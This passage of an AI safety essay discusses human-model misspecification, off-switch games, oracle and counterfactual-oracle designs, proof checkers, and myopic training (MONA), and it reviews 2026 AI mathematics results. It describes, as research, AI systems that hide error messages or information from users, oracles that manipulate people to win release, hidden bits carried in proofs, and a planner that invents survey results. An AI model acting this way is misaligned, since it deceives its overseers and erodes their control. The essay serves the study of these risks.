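where P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option *a*, Q(a) is the value of that option to them, and β measures how reliable they are. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the probabilities follow once they have to add up to 1. If β is zero, the person chooses at random. If β is very large, they almost always choose the best option. Researchers also call this the Boltzmann model, after the physicist whose equation for the energy of particles has the same form.

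The formula assumes that the worse a mistake is, the less often people make it, and that the option a person chooses most often is always the one they value most. These are strong assumptions, and a habit can violate both.

Suppose a commuter can take a bus that needs 35 minutes or a new tram that needs 25. All she cares about is arriving quickly. She has taken the bus for years, however, and has never looked at the tram timetable, so she takes the bus on nine mornings out of ten. The planner knows both journey times, measures value in minutes and has estimated from other commuters that β is 0.2 per minute. To explain her behaviour, it has to solve

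e^(0.2 × d) = 9

where d is how much more she values the bus journey than the tram journey. The answer is about 11 minutes. Since the bus is 10 minutes slower, the planner concludes that she enjoys riding the bus so much that it makes up for 21 minutes of travel. If the city replaced her bus with the tram, the planner would record a loss of 11 minutes a day for somebody who would gain 10.

More data would reduce the uncertainty in the planner's estimate without making it more accurate. The standard error is about 1.7 minutes after 100 mornings and about half a minute after 1,000. Comparing the model's forecasts with ticket sales would not expose the problem, because the model correctly predicts that she will take the bus on 90% of mornings as long as nothing changes. Changing β would not help either. A higher β lowers the estimate, but never below 10 minutes, because below that she would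 value the tram journey more than the bus journey. A lower β raises it, because someone who chooses almost at random needs a very strong preference to be so consistent.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a similar error in simulations. In one, a short-sighted person in a grid of squares walks towards a small reward nearby because they cannot see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one. The paper also compares the damage from such wrong assumptions with the effect of the irrationality itself, in randomly generated decision problems and a driving task. Using the wrong model of the person made the inferences much worse, while the kind of irrationality mattered far less as long as the observer had the right model of it. This suggests that a coarse model with a short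 list of biases can work well if the list contains the right one.

### Whether a better model would fix the error

The designers could add a model of a person who acts out of habit to the planner's list. The planner would then have two explanations for the commuter's behaviour, either that she loves buses or that she never looks at timetables. Both explanations predict that she will do the same thing each morning.

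Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this problem is. They split a person into a reward function, which describes what they want, and a decision procedure that turns it into behaviour. They assumed, unrealistically, that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, the observer cannot tell what the person wants, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some decision procedure connects them. The commuter may be trying to arrive quickly and doing it badly, or may be arriving late on purpose. Without further assumptions, acting on the best guess about what a person wants can, in the worst case, do at least half as much damage as acting on the most harmful guess possible.

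When two explanations fit equally well, scientists normally prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and found that this favours absurd explanations, such as that the commuter wants nothing and simply behaves as she does, or that she wants to do whatever she does. Both are about as short as an explanation can be, since they add almost nothing to a description of her behaviour. An explanation that most people would accept is longer because it has to specify her biases. Measuring simplicity this way also doesn't separate a sensible explanation from its opposite, in which her wants are reversed and she always chooses the worst option for satisfying them, because the opposite takes only two extra minus signs.

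The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, one in which these operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer. They support this with evidence that judgements of rationality differ between cultures, between people in the same culture, and within one person when the questions are reordered.

These results apply to detailed models of people as well as coarse ones. The observer in the proofs can predict people perfectly and still cannot tell what they want. Someone has to supply what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, such as the assumption that people who have tried both options usually choose the one they prefer. A whitelist is one way to supply them. For instance, the noisily rational chooser rules out the mirror image, because β cannot be negative. With the assumption about people who have tried both options,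 the city could also settle the question about the commuter by giving bus passengers a free week on the tram. If most of them stayed on the tram afterwards, the planner could conclude that habit had kept them on the bus, without needing a more detailed model of their psychology.

A list will never be exactly right, so the damage done by a small error also matters. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached one pessimistic and one optimistic answer about this damage. The pessimistic answer applies to choices on a continuous scale, such as how hard to press an accelerator. For any assumed model and any set of observations, they could construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose real preferences are very far from the inferred ones. The construction alters the person's behaviour at precisely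 the observed actions, and they consider such a case unlikely in practice.

The optimistic answer is a guarantee:

expected squared error in the inferred preferences ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how much the person's real behaviour differs from the assumed model, averaged over the situations they actually get into, and c measures how sharply behaviour depends on preferences. If the model gets twice as close to the truth, the limit on the error halves. The guarantee requires that both the real person and the model respond to preferences in an orderly way. For example, somebody who already prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this condition fails.

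It also fails for the commuter. If she takes the bus regardless of her preferences, her behaviour contains no information about them, so c is zero and the limit is infinite. The guarantee covers people whose mistakes still depend on what they want, such as those who undervalue the future or misjudge the odds, but not people acting purely from habit.

Hong and colleagues checked the guarantee with simulated biases and with ten real people who steered a spacecraft to a landing pad in a computer game. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then tried a series of assumed models that ranged from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. As the assumed model came closer to the real players, the estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily, with no sudden failures. The unknown preference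 in all these tests was a single number, so they are weak evidence about a planner that has to learn what a whole city wants. They suggest that a very simple model of a person, such as a pilot who underestimates gravity, can do well if it is accurate about the behaviour that matters for the task.

### When the operator sees only part of the situation

The operator a system works for also judges its results, usually without seeing everything the system has done. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Lang and colleagues (2024) that this limited view creates two risks in reinforcement learning from human feedback: deceptive inflation, in which the system makes its work look better than it is, and overjustification, in which it gives up real value to make a good impression. In one of Lang and colleagues'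 examples, the system has an incentive to hide error messages because evaluators give higher ratings when they don't see any.

Emmons and colleagues asked whether an assistant would also hide things if it had no such motive. They studied assistance games, in which a human and an assistant share a goal that only the human knows. An assistant's action is observation interference if another action would have had the same effect on the world and given the human strictly better information. They found that the assistant sometimes interferes even though it has exactly the same goal as the human.

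Some interference looks harmless. Suppose a user asks for a list of ten versions of a software package, and only the assistant knows which ones work with the rest of the system. If it can't tell her, its best action is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. A less comfortable case is an assistant trying to learn which type of computer a user prefers. It can make two machines of the same type look like different types and watch which one she picks. Both reasons to interfere disappear if the assistant and the human can tell each other everything they know and the human plays optimally. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because communication takes time and people sometimes misunderstand it.

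A noisily rational human creates another reason, which remains even if neither side knows anything that the other doesn't. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings for a command. One of them is worthless and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which states the exact values, or a short summary that says only which setting is better. With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average. If β is 1, the formula gives these results:

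| What the user sees | Chance of choosing the better setting | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Summary: about 4 against 0 | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Manual: 1 against 0 in half the cases, 7 against 0 in the other half | 73.1% and 99.9% | 3.86 |

The assistant therefore hides the manual. Emmons and colleagues proved that there are games like this for every β above zero. They explain the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, which is plausible, but the formula doesn't include length. The user does worse with the manual only because, under the formula, people often choose the wrong option when little is at stake. A real user who has just read which setting is better might choose it every time. The assistant would then be hiding the manual because of an error in the coarse model, and she would lose information for no benefit.

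β also determines how much the assistant decides for the user. In a simulation by Emmons and colleagues, a human chose one of five products. The value of each product was the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human saw only the first number, the assistant saw the second number for two of the products, and the assistant could hide products from the human. When β was 0.01, the human chose almost at random, and the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, which amounts to choosing for the human. As β rose, hiding so many products worked less well because it wasted what the human knew.

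The harm from getting β wrong follows from the rules of the game. An assistant that leaves only one product achieves an average value of about 1.21, while a human who reliably picks the best product she can see achieves about 1.33 without interference. If the assistant's coarse model wrongly treats a competent human as hopeless at choosing, the assistant will take the decision away from her and make a worse one while trying to help. Emmons and colleagues did not test this on people, and they list that as future work.

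### Asking before acting

An operator who can switch a system off has some protection against such errors, as long as the system lets her use the switch. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an AI can carry out an action, switch itself off, or wait for a human to allow or forbid the action. If the human is rational and knows everything relevant, an AI that is unsure what she wants does at least as well by waiting as by choosing either other option.

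A coarse model can weaken this incentive. Suppose the planner thinks a new timetable has a 70% chance of being good, worth +1, and a 30% chance of being bad, worth −1, and that the operator knows which it is. If the planner introduces the timetable without asking, the expected value is 0.4. If it asks, the expected value is 0.7 minus the operator's error rate, so asking is worthwhile only if she is wrong less than 30% of the time, which requires a β above about 0.85 for a noisily rational operator. A planner that believes her β is 0.5 expects her to be wrong 38% of the time, so it introduces the timetable without asking.

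Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, returned to a perfectly rational human but let each side see only part of the situation. In their main example, an AI has code that would delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows which of the two the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has the following values:

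| Human's system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human cannot tell whether its code is for the old system or the new one. Running the code is worth −1 on average on the old system, so she refuses, and +2 on the new system, so she agrees. The overall average is 1. The two do better if the AI asks only about code for the new system and runs code for the old system without asking, which at worst yields −1. She then allows the new-system code only on the new system, and the average rises to 1.75. The best arrangement therefore has the AI act without asking half the time, even though both sides want the same thing and neither makes a mistake.

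Garber and colleagues proved that the AI can always wait without loss if the human already knows everything relevant that the AI has observed. If the AI already knows everything relevant that the human has observed, it never needs to wait. Between these extremes, a better-informed human does not always get more deference. In a variant with three operating systems, a human who knows only the first digit of her version number does best with an AI that always asks. If she knows the full number, the best AI asks about only one of the two types of code. The average value rises from 1 to 4/3, but she has less control. Giving the AI more ways to send her messages can also reduce how often it asks, though it can always ask without loss if it can tell her everything it has seen.

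These games last for a single step and assume that asking carries no penalty, but they still show what a list of operator models has to include. If a model of the operator leaves out what she knows, the system has to make an assumption about it. The designers could make it assume that she has always seen everything it has seen. The AI in the file example would then always ask, which would lose 0.75 on average but keep the off switch working. The best argument for a coarse model of the operator is probably that the designers can choose the direction of the error in advance.

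A system that assumes the operator has seen everything has no reason to tell her anything. Emmons and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software on a machine where error logging is off. The best assistant turns logging on so that the user finds out whether the installation worked before she relies on it. It does this because its model of her includes the fact that she can't otherwise see the result. Assuming that the operator has seen everything makes the AI ask for permission, but it would also remove the AI's reason to give her the information she needs to answer well. The designers would have to require full reports separately.

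### What coarse models are worth

Limiting an AI to a short, fixed list of variables about each person protects against mind crime if the system cannot get around the limit. The value of this protection depends on the task. A transit planner has little reason to simulate individual passengers in detail, so the restriction prevents something that was already unlikely. An AI that negotiates or gives personal advice would benefit far more from detailed simulations of people, so mind crime is more likely if it is unrestricted. It would also lose the most performance if it had to represent everybody with two numbers.

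Coarse models are less certain to reduce manipulation. A planner whose only model of the operator is a value for β could not tailor an argument to her fears, although how much knowing her fears would add to persuasion is a separate question. But as the manual example shows, a single number about a person is enough to give a system an incentive to hide information from her. Since even a crude model of approval can spoil the audit, the planner's list should include commuters but not the council.

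Despite these gains, the system will misread what people want. Most of these errors do not involve deception, so an independent audit has a fair chance of catching them. For example, the council may ask why the design has so few trams. But it may also see full buses every morning and draw the same conclusion as the planner. A detailed model of the commuter could have suggested that she had never looked at the tram timetable. With a coarse model, somebody has to think of that possibility and add it to the list.

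For a transit system, this drawback seems acceptable. Planners have studied commuters for decades, the relevant habits are few, and giving people a free week on the tram costs little. The designers can use their own knowledge of people in place of the knowledge they withhold from the machine. This works less well for broader tasks, such as working out how people want to live, because designers couldn't write a short list of the mistakes people make about that or let them try a different society for a week.

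## Dealing with people only through a narrow formal interface

Designers can also restrict what passes between a system and people, without limiting what the system knows. With a narrow formal interface, people turn a need into a formal problem, the system solves it, and the result reaches them only through a mechanical checker or a very small answer channel. For example, a city could ask for twenty station sites that put every home within 800 metres of a station. The system would return twenty map references, and a short program would measure the distances. The system could not mislead the council with a report praising the design, because it would send only the map references.

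This protection doesn't depend on the system's internals. Even a hostile system with a perfect model of every council member could do little with that model through a narrow enough channel. But people have to translate the need into a formal problem themselves, and they may leave out things that matter.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics offers the strictest version. A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and tests whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Operators don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof or understand why it works. A computer can routinely check proofs that can take years to find. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) surveys research on such tools for its bearing on AI safety.

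*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* describes how operators could get useful work out of an AI whose goals they don't trust. The operators isolate the AI, ask it formally specified questions and release only provably correct answers. The AI can then output only what the question determines, or nothing.

The operators could make the channel as narrow as possible by looking only at the checker's verdict and deleting the proof unread. The verdict carries at most one bit, and as long as the checker works, no false theorem passes. The system can only withhold a proof that it could have found. Reading the proof widens the channel, because most theorems have many valid proofs and the choice among them can carry a message. A long proof with 10,000 places where either of two steps would work can hold 10,000 bits of hidden text and still pass the checker.

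The checker guarantees that the answer meets the specification, which is the formal statement of the problem, but it cannot check whether the specification matches what people wanted.

### Choosing from a list

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. It deliberately assumes the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, escaping earns it the highest possible reward, and at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle would always give such an answer.

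The low-bandwidth oracle can only pick from a list of answers that people have written and know or strongly believe to be safe. Suppose the city's engineers have drawn up ten optional tram lines. Building or omitting each one gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible networks, so the oracle's choice carries at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Ordinary computer text uses eight bits per character, so this is barely more than one letter.

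However, a thousand 10-bit answers can together carry 10,000 bits, or 1,250 characters, which is enough for a persuasive letter of about 200 words. Anything else people can observe can also carry information. If an answer can arrive at any of 1,024 distinguishable moments, its timing may carry another 10 bits, so the operators should release every answer at a fixed time.

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider people who trust only messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two oracles for half the answer each. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. If they can judge only the complete answer, both oracles gain by delivering a dangerous message in two harmless-looking halves. A single oracle could do the same over many questions, so its reward has to be episodic, meaning that the reward for each answer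 doesn't depend on anything that happens later.

Counting bits doesn't measure harm, because ten bits are enough to pick the worst of the 1,024 networks. The engineers who write the list therefore have to make sure that none of the networks would be a disaster. The list does prevent the system from designing a network of its own to exploit the council's weaknesses. In the earlier audit example, an oracle that picked any network the council would like would pick a good one a third of the time. A hostile oracle could do worse by always choosing a bad network that looks good, but only if the engineers had put one on the list.

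The reward can bring the problem of approval back. For a question about which company's shares will do best, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward of

(n − r)/(n − 1)

where n is the number of companies on the list and r is the rank that the chosen company actually achieves. The best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0. Many useful questions have no such ranking. Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, which offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, gives the example of choosing one of a million AI safety projects to fund. People could fund the team the oracle names and another team at random, then reward the oracle if they judge a year later that its team did better.

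The oracle's answer carries only about 20 bits, but the oracle earns its reward by predicting what the judges will think. It may therefore name a team that is good at impressing judges. A system that communicates through a narrow channel can still have a very detailed human model, and this scoring method rewards it for having one.

Publishing an answer can also make it true. If the oracle predicts that a share will rise, investors may buy it and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it.

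### Answers that nobody is supposed to read

Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, deals with self-fulfilling answers and can give much longer ones. It works as follows:

1. People ask for something they can measure later, such as the number of passengers on a new tram line in its first year.
2. The oracle records its prediction, and a random process decides whether to hide it. Hiding it is called an erasure event and happens rarely.
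3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the prediction.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the prediction. An automatic system waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise, F is the true figure, o is the prediction and S is a scoring rule. A common choice for S is −(F − o)². The expected penalty then equals the variance of F plus the squared distance between o and the average value of F. Since the oracle controls only the distance, it does best by predicting the average that F would have if nobody read the answer.

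The oracle gains nothing by talking people into releasing it, because its reward is already fixed at zero whenever they read its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this with a causal influence diagram, a graph of decisions, chance events and utilities whose arrows mark what affects what. In the diagram, no path leads from the world in which people read the answer to the oracle's reward.

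Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the prediction (an erasure event), each company made a profit of 0 to 25. Otherwise, it made 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from erasure events, and its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the others. When a perfect counterfactual forecast was published, actual profits were 30% above it, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6.

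An oracle rewarded for its published forecasts would have predicted 10.5 for the same company. That forecast is exactly right, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but 4.5 of the profit exists only because of the forecast.

A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it is well suited to warnings. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. If the oracle predicts a dangerous crush at the central station, the city can widen the platforms. But the method works only if people measure the result whenever a forecast is erased. To learn how many passengers a line would attract, the city must be willing to build it without having read the forecast. It also must not ask another oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which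 people read the second oracle's answer.

One entrant in Armstrong's contest suggested a more ambitious question. If the oracle's prediction was erased, people would spend a week watching events and then write the most useful message they could to their past selves, which the oracle would have to predict. The entrant then noticed a serious flaw. If a hostile AI appeared during that week, it might write the message itself, and an accurate oracle would deliver it a week early. If oracles passed such messages back through one another, the hostile AI could be much further in the future. People could break this chain by not using any oracle after an erasure for the period the erased prediction covered, but that wouldn't help against a hostile AI that appeared within the week.

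The counterfactual design removes the oracle's own motive to manipulate people, but a long answer can still contain someone else's manipulation. For example, a perfect prediction of a lobbyist's speech against the tram is as persuasive as the speech itself. The design also assumes that the trained system pursues the reward its designers specified. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that counterfactual oracles can be much safer than ordinary ones, to the extent that the design makes the system blind to the consequences of its predictions. Full blindness is unlikely to arise by default, and nobody knows how to train a system to have it.

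Proofs avoid several of these difficulties, because a theorem is true whether or not anyone reads the proof. Giammona proposed asking a counterfactual oracle for a machine-checkable proof of an important theorem, with a penalty of 1 if the checker rejects the proof and 0 if it accepts it. He also suggested choosing the checker at random from several programs, so that a proof exploiting a bug in one of them would often fail.

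### A system that studies only science

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes STEM AI, which is supposed to know nothing about people, whereas an oracle can know a great deal about them. Its developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal workings to make sure that it wasn't modelling anything else. The result would resemble the science-only system that Garrabrant and Shah discussed.

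Hubinger doesn't think ignorance alone makes such a system safe. He expects the most capable versions would still have goals that put them at odds with people. Restricting what the system thinks about may also fail, because it could build another model that thinks about other subjects. He thinks developers might address these problems by preventing the system from developing any internal process that searches for ways to achieve a goal, or by making every such process myopic, so that it works for an immediate score and gets no credit for what it makes possible later. He hopes both would be easier without human models, since modelling an agent tends to make a system more like one.

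According to Hubinger, a STEM AI working on protein folding or nanotechnology could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. His main objection is that it couldn't help researchers make later AI systems safe, because that would require thinking about people. It might therefore help others build powerful AI without making that AI any safer.

This seems slightly too strong. Some safety research consists of theorems, such as the results on assistants that hide information and on AI systems that wait for permission. Once somebody stated such a theorem, a STEM AI could prove it without knowing that one player in the game represented a person. But people would still have to state the right theorem, which is often most of the work.

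### Who writes the formal problem

Suppose a city asks for the cheapest network that puts every home within 800 metres of a station and runs a train every four minutes. A checker can confirm that a network meets both conditions. The cheapest one may still put a station across a motorway from the homes it serves, because the specification measures distance in a straight line. Its engineers switch to walking distance and run the solver again, but now the trains are too small. They correct that, and the next network has stations without lifts.

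Such omissions are systematic, because a solver that minimises cost will leave out anything that costs money and isn't in the specification. Goodhart's law therefore applies even without a human model. But without one, the solver has not tailored the flaws to the council, so the independent audit still works.

Suppose the specification allows all 100 good designs from the earlier audit example and excludes 95% of the 900 bad ones. Of the 145 designs that remain, 69% are good. If the council makes mistakes at the same rates as before, its inspection leaves 90 good and 9 bad designs, so 91% are good, compared with 33% with inspection alone. The real figure would be lower, because the search for savings is more likely to pick the bad designs that the specification failed to exclude, but the council would still reject four out of five of them.

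In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant say that to avoid human models, people, or systems that don't model people, must turn useful tasks into well-specified, human-independent ones. Transport planners can do much of this for trams, but not for broader questions about how people should live. If an AI writes the specification instead, that AI needs a human model, and the risk moves to it.

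In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The checker verified the Lean code but could not compare it with the paper.

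### Guarantees about a world with people in it

Some researchers want more than a guarantee about a single answer. They propose a guardrail, a component that uses a model of the world to predict the effects of another AI's actions and blocks the harmful ones. Worden argues in *AI and World Models* (draft, January 2026) that such a model must include people. Descriptions of world models usually focus on physics, but AI can do as much unforeseen harm in social life. A guardrail that modelled only physics could stop a robot from dropping a crate on somebody's foot, but could not stop a chatbot from encouraging a dangerous state of mind.

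Worden considers this a daunting research problem. Physicists can say fairly precisely where a theory holds, as with Newton's mechanics, which works at speeds far below that of light. Theories of society have no such clear limits and rarely predict what people will do. With good physical models, engineers could prove that two trams will never occupy the same stretch of track, but they couldn't prove in the same way that nobody will get hurt on the platform if the next tram doesn't come after a football match.

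One possible answer is a guardrail that accounts for the uncertainty. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed Scientist AI, a system that forms theories about the world without acting on it and assigns probabilities to several possible answers instead of choosing one. It could estimate the risk of another AI's proposed action. Worden believes Bengio intends these theories to cover the social world. Worden also accepts that a guardrail could use modest social theories that allow a wide range of outcomes. Such a guardrail would block more actions, making it safer but less useful, especially for tasks that involve people.

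Advocates of guaranteed safety could also promise less. Worden's own example of good engineering is the steam locomotive, whose safety case can ignore streets, fields and beaches because the locomotive almost never leaves its rails. A system that can only return twenty map references is similarly limited. His argument is therefore a much bigger problem for a guardrail around a general-purpose assistant than for a narrow interface, provided that someone else checks how the stations will affect the city.

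Worden suggests a narrower system, Engineer AI, which would design devices such as computer programs and supply a theory of each that ordinary software could check. To illustrate, he asked several online AI services for a program to calculate a circle's area from points where it crosses two axes, and an explanation of why the program was correct. Most succeeded, but some programs were wrong and some explanations didn't match the program. A proof checker could keep rejecting faulty attempts until one passed. Worden acknowledges that proving a device safe in use would still require a model of the world.

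### What these systems achieve

DeepMind's AlphaFold is the clearest evidence that a system can be useful without modelling people. In 2020, it predicted the three-dimensional shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. It learned from the sequences and known structures of proteins, not from human prose. Biologists already knew which question they wanted answered and could test the predictions by experiment, so AlphaFold needed no information about why they wanted the answer.

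AI mathematics has advanced much further since then, but with systems that contain a lot of information about people. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 points on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The Decoder reported that it was a general-purpose language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and that three former medallists graded them. That October, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing solutions the keeper of the problem list had missed, a useful result that came from searching human writing.

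In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research problems. It acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish without expert review whether such proofs are correct. By August, OpenAI had published ten results with machine-checked Lean proofs that contained no unproved steps. Each problem had been open for at least ten years, according to Quartz (2026). A single model found the arguments, helped people write them up and then translated them into Lean. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the solutions would cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

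The Navier–Stokes solution followed in September. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find it and formalising and verifying it took another 17. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes them as 372 families of related results from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time.

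Only about 42% of the main results in the mathematics manuscripts OpenAI released have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three papers less than 24 hours after releasing them. According to Mint, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more papers to fix problems with their proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. A proof checker is very good at finding sign errors, but it cannot check whether a correctly proved statement is the one the paper was supposed to prove. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and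 worries mainly about those without a Lean proof.

Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI thought of some of the questions, because they were so specific or contradicted what experts believed, and suspect that the model posed some of them itself. If so, people had handed over part of the specification to the model as well as the solution. In pure mathematics, the worst result may be a true theorem that nobody needed, but a planner that chose its own problem could do far more damage to a city.

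A narrow output did not mean that the system was ignorant:

| System | Output | Check | Did it learn from human text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, 2020 | Protein structures | Laboratory measurements | No |
| OpenAI's olympiad model, 2025 | Proofs in ordinary language | Three former medallists | Yes, though OpenAI did not disclose the data |
| OpenAI's Astra, August 2026 | Ten results with Lean proofs | Lean, for all ten | Yes, as a general-purpose language model |
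| OpenAI's unnamed model, October 2026 | 722 manuscripts | Lean, for about 42% of the main results | Almost certainly, since it writes papers in English |

AlphaFold therefore remains the best example of success without a human model, but its task was far narrower than the general scientific work Hubinger had in mind. The mathematical systems show that mechanical checking can make powerful AI more useful, but we can learn little from them about what a system could do if it had never read anything written by people.

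Mathematicians also want more than a verdict. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of the October papers so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. If a checker has confirmed the theorem, an unreadable proof doesn't reduce safety and may even improve it, because it can't persuade anybody of anything. But people who want to learn from a proof have to read it. OpenAI says it also has a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. Five physicists want to be convinced that the proof is correct before they release it. At 3,000 characters a page, it contains more than 27 million bits for them to read.

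## Models of the operator that look one step ahead

A narrow formal interface suits tasks that people can state precisely and a program can check. For most other tasks, somebody has to read the system's proposals and judge them, and a system that learns from those judgements will learn to predict them. Some designers let the system predict the operator's next judgement as well as it can, but train it so that it gains nothing from influencing later ones.

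*Open Problems in Myopia*, a post that Hubinger co-wrote, calls an agent time-limited myopic if it gives no weight to future rewards. This is attractive mainly because it protects against manipulation that builds up slowly. An AI transit planner might praise one council member in spring, suggest a convenient study in summer and get its network approved in autumn. Each step looks harmless, so the council has little chance of noticing the plan. But if the planner gets no credit in spring for what happens in autumn, training gives it no reason to start.

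Myopia limits how the system uses its knowledge of people without reducing that knowledge. A myopic planner might predict every council vote for the next ten years and still optimise only for the next one. A short-sighted model of the council, which predicts only its reaction to the next proposal, would protect people much less than myopia does, because a planner with a long horizon could apply the model repeatedly. If the model predicts the council's mood after a meeting from its mood before, the planner can apply it ten times to predict the mood after ten meetings, and search for a sequence of proposals that ends in approval.

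### A trick that pays off later

Suppose the planner first designs a passenger survey and then a network, which the council judges largely by the survey's results. A biased survey asks only about things the planner's network does well. The council sees little use in it and gives it an approval of 0, but the network later earns a reward of 10. A proper survey gets an approval of 1 and leads to a network that earns 5. The planner could also invent impressive results and present them as a finished survey. The council would give that an approval of 2, then find out and give the network a reward of 0.

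| First step | Approval now | Reward later | Score in ordinary training | Score in one-step training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased survey | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Proper survey | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Invented results | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the planner has only the two surveys to choose from, ordinary training leads it to pick the biased one and one-step training leads it to pick the proper one. For one-step training to have this effect, the council only has to prefer the proper survey; it doesn't have to recognise the biased one as a trick. If the council liked both equally, one-step training would favour neither.

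Once the planner can invent results, one-step training leads it to do so. Ordinary training would not, because the planner loses a lot of reward when the council discovers the lie. Myopia therefore removes both the reward for preparing a deception and the penalty for a lie discovered later.

Giving the future a low weight is less safe than giving it none. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies the next step's reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The biased survey scores higher than the proper one if 10γ > 1 + 5γ, that is, when γ is above 0.2. If the biased survey's later reward were 100 instead of 10, a γ just above 0.01 would be enough.

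### How MONA works

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The senior author is Rohin Shah, who argued for human modelling against Garrabrant. In a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe a situation in which developers know that a system will do bad things and that they won't be able to tell when.

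Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for actions that maximise

r(s₁, a₁) + γr(s₂, a₂) + γ²r(s₃, a₃) + …

where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and the later terms are expected values. MONA maximises only

r(s₁, a₁) + A(s₁, a₁)

where A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The system can still learn to carry out long plans, because A rewards steps that look useful for the future. But the foresight comes from the overseer's prediction and never from the results.

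Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show how MONA changes a system's incentives. A system has an incentive to control anything that lies on a path from its action to its reward. In ordinary training, these paths run through every later situation and reward, but in MONA they end at the current situation, reward and approval. One path still runs through the overseer's opinion of the current step, and Farquhar and colleagues state that the system has an incentive to manipulate that opinion.

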